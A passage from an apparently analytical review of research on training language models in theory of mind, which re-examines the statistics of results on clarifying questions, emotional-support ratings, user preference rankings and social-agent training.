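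The table compares the untrained model, the same model with a prompt that encourages it to ask clarifying questions, and two of the four trained versions. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method. Online DPO trains the model to prefer the better of two replies.

| Task | Untrained | Prompt to ask questions | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
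| Code (pass rate) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 16.5% |

All four trained versions beat both the untrained model and the prompt on all three tasks, but the individual gains are less certain. PPO's 4.7-point gain on code has an unpaired z-score of 2.5 if the test used all 600 problems that Wu and colleagues collected. However, all six published pass rates correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 300, which suggests that the test used only 300 problems. The z-score would then be 1.8. The largest gain in mathematics, 5.5 points on 200 problems, has a z-score of 1.6.

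If a theory-of-mind method had raised Llama's BLEU score on documents by 6.3 points, as PPO did here, Gong and colleagues' test with 100 articles would very probably have detected it. But their code test would probably have missed a gain as large as PPO's.

The PPO model was trained and tested on the same kind of task, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user both times. Its success therefore fits the pattern in the story experiments, where gains were largest on tests that resembled the training data. But Wu and colleagues also found a benefit with real users. In their study of 201 people writing documents with an AI assistant, their trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%, relative to models without this training.

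None of this training mentioned beliefs or knowledge, so the improvement could come from a habit of asking questions as much as from better theory of mind. Two other projects trained models to reason about mental states within a conversation. *Infusing Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that its dialogue agents scored up to 18.9% higher than the best untrained version of Qwen2.5-3B, and up to 6.9% higher for the 7B model. Both figures are the best results for that model size, so they probably overstate the typical gain. The agents also behaved more strategically and built better relationships with their conversation partners.

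*Beyond Words* (2026) is closer to the problem that Chang and colleagues identified. It studies cases where a user's beliefs about a task differ from its actual state, which 11 leading models often failed to notice. The project used RL to train a model on records of interactions that link the user's beliefs to the actual state of the task. The model became consistently better at reasoning about users' mental states and also did better on the tasks. Neither project compared its training with story-based training on the same model, so it is unclear whether the gains came from using conversations.

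## Emotional-support conversations and the judgment of users

Gong and colleagues also tested the same seven modified models in simulated conversations about personal problems. The methods looked better here than in mathematics, physics and code, where they made no detectable difference, and the ratings changed significantly in most of the published tests. But when 100 people ranked the models' replies, they had no clear preference.

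### Ratings on seven dimensions

The conversations came from two datasets, with 300 items from each. *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025) contains about 16,000 questions and answers. A language model condensed about 6,300 of them from sessions between health coaches and people caring for hospice or palliative patients. GPT-3.5 wrote the rest, on topics such as anxiety and family conflict. The other dataset, Emotional-Support-Conversation (ESC), covers emotional support more broadly.

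Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro rate replies from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions. Gong and colleagues used the same dimensions for both datasets but do not name the rater, which was presumably also a language model. The table shows changes on MentalChat16K for two of the seven modified models. An asterisk marks a published p-value below 0.05.

| Dimension | What earns a high rating | GPT-4o with perspective taking | Llama with RL |
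|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Grasping the user's concern without jumping to conclusions | +0.49* | +0.18* |
| Empathy | Showing compassion and validating feelings | +0.39* | +0.10* |
| Safety | Avoiding harmful language, giving reliable information | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Open-mindedness | Showing respect, without judgment | +0.14* | +0.02 |
| Clarity | Being clear, concise and encouraging | +0.16* | +0.18* |
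| Ethics | Stating the limits of the reply, suggesting professional help in complex cases | +0.04 | −0.35* |
| Holistic approach | Covering the problem from several angles | +0.16* | −0.13* |

The overall score is the average of the seven.

| Model | MentalChat16K | ESC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.37 | 7.45 |
| with foresee and reflect | 7.39 | 7.50 |
| with perspective taking | 7.49* | 7.53* |
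| with SFT | 7.36 | 7.39* |
| with RL | 7.38 | 7.39* |
| GPT-4o | 7.37 | 7.36 |
| with foresee and reflect | 7.58* | 7.54* |
| with perspective taking | 7.58* | 7.42* |
| with SFT | 7.40 | 7.47* |

The seven dimensions and the overall score give 112 comparisons across both datasets. Of these, 57 were significant increases and 12 were significant decreases. If no method had any effect, about 11 comparisons would have been significant by chance with a one-sided test in each direction, as on ChatBench. With two-sided p-values and Holm's correction, five of the 14 changes in the overall score remain significant. All five are gains, and four of them are for GPT-4o.

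These gains probably don't come from better theory of mind, as the story tests measure it. RL raised Llama's ToMi score by 20 points but did not improve its overall rating on either dataset. The perspective-taking prompt lowered both models' ToMi scores but raised their overall ratings on both datasets.

### Lower ethics ratings

RL lowered Llama's ethics rating by 0.35 points on MentalChat16K and 0.40 on ESC, and SFT lowered it by 0.27 and 0.16, respectively. Three of these four losses would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 112 comparisons. Gong and colleagues warn that SFT and RL can increase safety and ethical risks.

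The ethics rating depends largely on whether the model explains that its reply is only informational and refers people to professionals. Both training methods used stories with short answers, so the models may have learned to leave such remarks out. The omission could matter a great deal to someone in a crisis, but some participants in the user study called it "overkill" when a model urged them to seek professional help just because they had mentioned feeling down. SFT had mixed effects on the separate safety rating, raising it by 0.16 points on MentalChat16K and lowering it by 0.11 on ESC.

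### Why 0.1 points can be significant

A gain of 0.12 points on a ten-point scale was significant here, while a change of several percentage points on ChatBench was not. The published effect sizes make it possible to estimate how precise the ratings are. They match the formula

$$r = \frac{z}{\sqrt{n}},$$

with $n = 300$ conversations. For GPT-4o with perspective taking on MentalChat16K, $r$ is 0.44, so $z$ is about 7.7. The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, but dividing the average gain by $z$ still gives a reasonable estimate of the standard error:

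$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{0.21}{7.7} \approx 0.027 \text{ points}.$$

Multiplying by $\sqrt{300}$ gives a standard deviation of about 0.47 points, or about 5% of the 1-to-10 scale, for the difference between the two models' ratings on the same item. On ChatBench, the corresponding figure for Llama was between 17% and 40% of the scale, depending on how much a paired comparison would have helped.

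The ratings vary less partly because each score averages seven graded judgments, whereas an answer on ChatBench is either right or wrong. The rater also used only a narrow part of the scale. In Xu and colleagues' evaluation, all 21 fine-tuned models averaged between 7.66 and 8.04. The Wilcoxon test is also paired, unlike the test used for ChatBench. With a standard error of about 0.03, it can reliably detect a gain of 0.08 points.

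These p-values only address whether the same rater would probably favour the same model again on similar conversations.

### What a gain of 0.2 points is worth

If the differences between ratings follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.44 means that GPT-4o with perspective taking got the higher rating in about 67% of the MentalChat16K conversations. For Llama with the same prompt on ESC, an effect size of 0.14 means about 56%. The GPT-4o result would be a noticeable improvement if users agreed with the rater.

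Other evidence suggests that people agree with such ratings only loosely. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) compared people's choices between two conversations with a language model's empathy scores. Each extra point of difference in score raised the odds that people preferred the higher-rated conversation by 15%. If the paper's scale is comparable, a difference of 0.21 points would raise those odds by only about 3%, moving an even split to less than 51%.

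In Xu and colleagues' data, people and AI judges disagreed about the effect of training on the model Vicuna. After training on the GPT-3.5 conversations, its average rating from the two AI judges rose from 7.20 to 7.85. Four human evaluators ranked the replies of seven models from best to worst, and Vicuna's average rank worsened slightly after the training, from 3.75 to 4.00. The human evaluation covered only 50 questions, so the change in rank may be noise, but people evidently did not see a large improvement.

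### Whether the rater rewards a style

The foresee-and-reflect prompt instructs the model to write a "comprehensive" answer in a "supportive tone". The rating scheme rewards comprehensive and encouraging replies, so a model could score higher by following these instructions without understanding the user any better. The perspective-taking prompt overlaps less with the scheme because it is about the user's knowledge, goals and assumptions, but it produced the largest gains in listening and empathy. Gong and colleagues did not include a control prompt requesting warm, thorough replies without mentioning the user's mind. Such a control would help separate the effect of style instructions from that of better understanding the user.

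AI judges differ in which style they rate highest. Xu and colleagues trained three versions of each of seven models, one on the GPT-3.5 conversations, one on the real counselling sessions, and one on both. For listening, GPT-4 Turbo rated the version trained on the GPT-3.5 conversations highest for all seven models. Gemini Pro, by their count, rated the version trained on real sessions highest for all seven. They suggest that GPT-4 may favour language similar to its own.

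*JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a case in which people and AI judges agreed that one reply was warmer and the other more direct, but not about which was better. Of 21 language models, 15 preferred the warmer reply, while four of seven people preferred the more direct one. This is only one example with very few people, and the warmer reply was cut off in the source data.

AI judges can still be useful for specific qualities. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that GPT-4o's ratings agreed best with people's on empathy and respectful tone. Its ratings on ethical questions needed more caution, and people also agreed less with each other on those questions. The gains in empathy may therefore be real changes in how the replies sound, but this doesn't show whether users want them.

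### What 100 users preferred

Gong and colleagues recruited 100 people online and assigned 50 to each model family. Each participant chose one of six topics, such as sleep problems or a breakup, and had a three-round conversation about it. In every round, they ranked unlabelled replies from all versions, shown in random order. The conversation then continued from the reply they liked best. Because every version worked from the same history, the study compared individual replies rather than whole conversations with a single version.

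| Version | GPT-4o: average rank | GPT-4o: ranked first | Llama: average rank | Llama: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.53 | 21.9% | 3.09 | 19.2% |
| Foresee and reflect | 2.48 | 29.1% | 2.97 | 23.8% |
| Perspective taking | 2.43 | 26.5% | 2.88 | 23.2% |
| SFT | 2.56 | 22.5% | 2.98 | 22.5% |
| RL | | | 3.08 | 11.3% |

Lower ranks are better. Random ranking would give an average rank of 2.5 for the four GPT-4o versions and 3 for the five Llama versions. The two prompts did best in both families, but the differences are tiny.

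To test them, Gong and colleagues used Kendall's $W$, which measures how far people agree in their rankings. If $k$ is the number of versions and $\bar{r}_j$ the average rank of version $j$, then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_j \left(\bar{r}_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2}{k(k^2-1)}.$$

$W$ is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if all versions have the same average rank. Multiplying it by the number of people $n$ and by $k-1$ gives the Friedman statistic:

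$$\chi^2 = n(k-1)W.$$

For GPT-4o, $W$ was 0.0152, which gives a statistic of $50 \times 3 \times 0.0152 = 2.28$ and a p-value of 0.52. For Llama, $W$ was 0.0039, the statistic is 0.79, and the p-value is 0.94. If 50 people ranked the replies at random, $W$ would average 1/50, or 0.02, so both groups agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

Llama with RL came first in only 17 of 151 rankings, while an equal split five ways would give it about 30. But the five shares together do not differ significantly from an equal split (p ≈ 0.09), even when the test treats all rankings as independent. They are not fully independent, because each person gave three.

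### Which preferences the user study could have missed

Gong and colleagues calculated that 37 people in the GPT-4o group and 30 in the Llama group would give 80% power to detect a $W$ of 0.10. With 50 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a $W$ as small as about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for Llama.

A simple case shows what such values mean. Suppose people prefer one of four versions to each of the others with probability $p$, and don't distinguish between the other three. Then

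$$W = 2.4\,(p - 0.5)^2.$$

A $W$ of 0.10 corresponds to a version that wins 70% of its comparisons. If it won only 55%, $W$ would be 0.006, and detecting a preference that small with 80% power would take about 600 people. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong shared preference, but it could easily have failed to detect a slight one.

It is also evidence that people did not share the automated rater's preferences. On MentalChat16K, the automated rater rated GPT-4o with either prompt higher than the unmodified model in roughly two thirds of conversations. If participants had preferred both prompts over the other two versions that often, $W$ would have been about 0.09, and the study would have had about 90% power to detect the preference.

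A low $W$ can also arise when people have strong preferences that cancel out, and the participants' comments suggest that this happened to some extent. Some wanted the model to acknowledge their feelings before it gave advice, while others found such replies long-winded and preferred a short list of things to do. Several complained that the models went straight to solutions without first asking questions. Participants with strong preferences would probably have kept choosing the same version over the three rounds, but Gong and colleagues do not report whether they did.

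They also point out that the best-ranked version varied by topic. For GPT-4o, the unmodified model ranked first for breakups, and foresee and reflect ranked first for depression. However, the breakup result comes from 12 rankings, or about four people, and some version has to come first for each topic even if all are equally good. An appendix to the paper calls the improvements "perceptible and valuable", but neither the overall test nor these small groups support that claim.

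### Differences that users may not notice

Replies that rank equally may not be equally good for people. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, replying to each as itself, as a close friend and as a therapist. As a friend, it agreed more often with the writer's interpretation of events, while as a therapist, it more often offered a different one.

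In a preregistered study, 94 people rated some of the replies for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. The friend's replies averaged 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. The 90% confidence interval for the difference, adjusted for participants, ran from −0.08 to 0.27. This interval lies within the ±0.50 limits that Chi and colleagues had set in advance, so the two were equivalent by that generous standard. Gong and colleagues did not run an equivalence test of this kind.

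The raters often missed the difference in content. Two clinically trained annotators both identified 30 instances of agreement with the writer's view, and the raters noticed 18 of them. Two AI judges matched the annotators' average ratings fairly well, so an automated rater may detect real differences that users overlook. But a prompt to take the user's perspective might also make a model agree too readily with the user's account, and none of the seven MentalChat16K dimensions measures this directly.

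### Social agents trained to describe mental states

Other researchers have found larger benefits from training models to think about their conversation partner as they talk. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used simulated encounters in which two agents have private goals. In one encounter, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one friend wants to keep and the other wants to share.

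Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to describe what it and its partner believe, want or feel before each reply in a conversation. To create the training data, they had the model write two such descriptions at a given point in a conversation, and two possible replies for each description. They then simulated up to four more turns from every reply, and a language model scored how well both agents achieved their goals. They trained the model on the descriptions and replies that led to the best scores.

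They tested it on 450 conversations, covering 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters each. GPT-5-mini rated goal achievement and new knowledge from 0 to 10 and the effect on the relationship from −5 to 5. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, describes mental states first | Trained on replies only | Trained on descriptions and replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
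| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.17 | 3.65 | 4.18 | 4.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.62 | 4.74 | 4.88 | 5.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.82 | 4.41 | 4.45 | 5.15 |

The full training raised scores by 0.43 to 1.33 points over the untrained models. The gains shrink to 0.23, 0.17 and 0.70 points when the comparison is with training on replies only, which is the fairest test of the mental-state descriptions. For Qwen2.5-3B, most of the improvement therefore came from learning successful replies.

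Hwang and colleagues report no significance tests for these gains. Three repeated runs had standard deviations of 0.04 for relationship, 0.29 for knowledge and 0.13 for goals. If these variations are independent, run-to-run variation alone would give the difference between two averages a standard error of about 0.15. Llama's lead of 0.70 is well above that, but the Qwen models' leads of 0.23 and 0.17 are not clearly distinguishable from noise.

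The ranking also depends on the judge. On the 70 hardest conversations, GPT-5-mini rated the fully trained Qwen2.5-7B at 4.48 and the untrained version that describes mental states first at 4.18. Gemini rated the untrained version higher, at 4.80 compared with 4.70. Human reviewers checked only whether GPT-5-mini's explanations were valid, in 25 conversations, so their check does not show that people would have given similar ratings.

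In the main experiment, where both agents used the same trained model, the average goal score on the hardest conversations was 0.61 points higher for the 3B model and 0.46 higher for the 7B model than for untrained models that also described mental states. When the partner was an untrained Qwen model, the change ranged from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.29. With the two largest partners, the 7B model gained 0.03. A human user resembles the untrained partner more closely than the trained one, but Hwang and colleagues did not test their agents with people.
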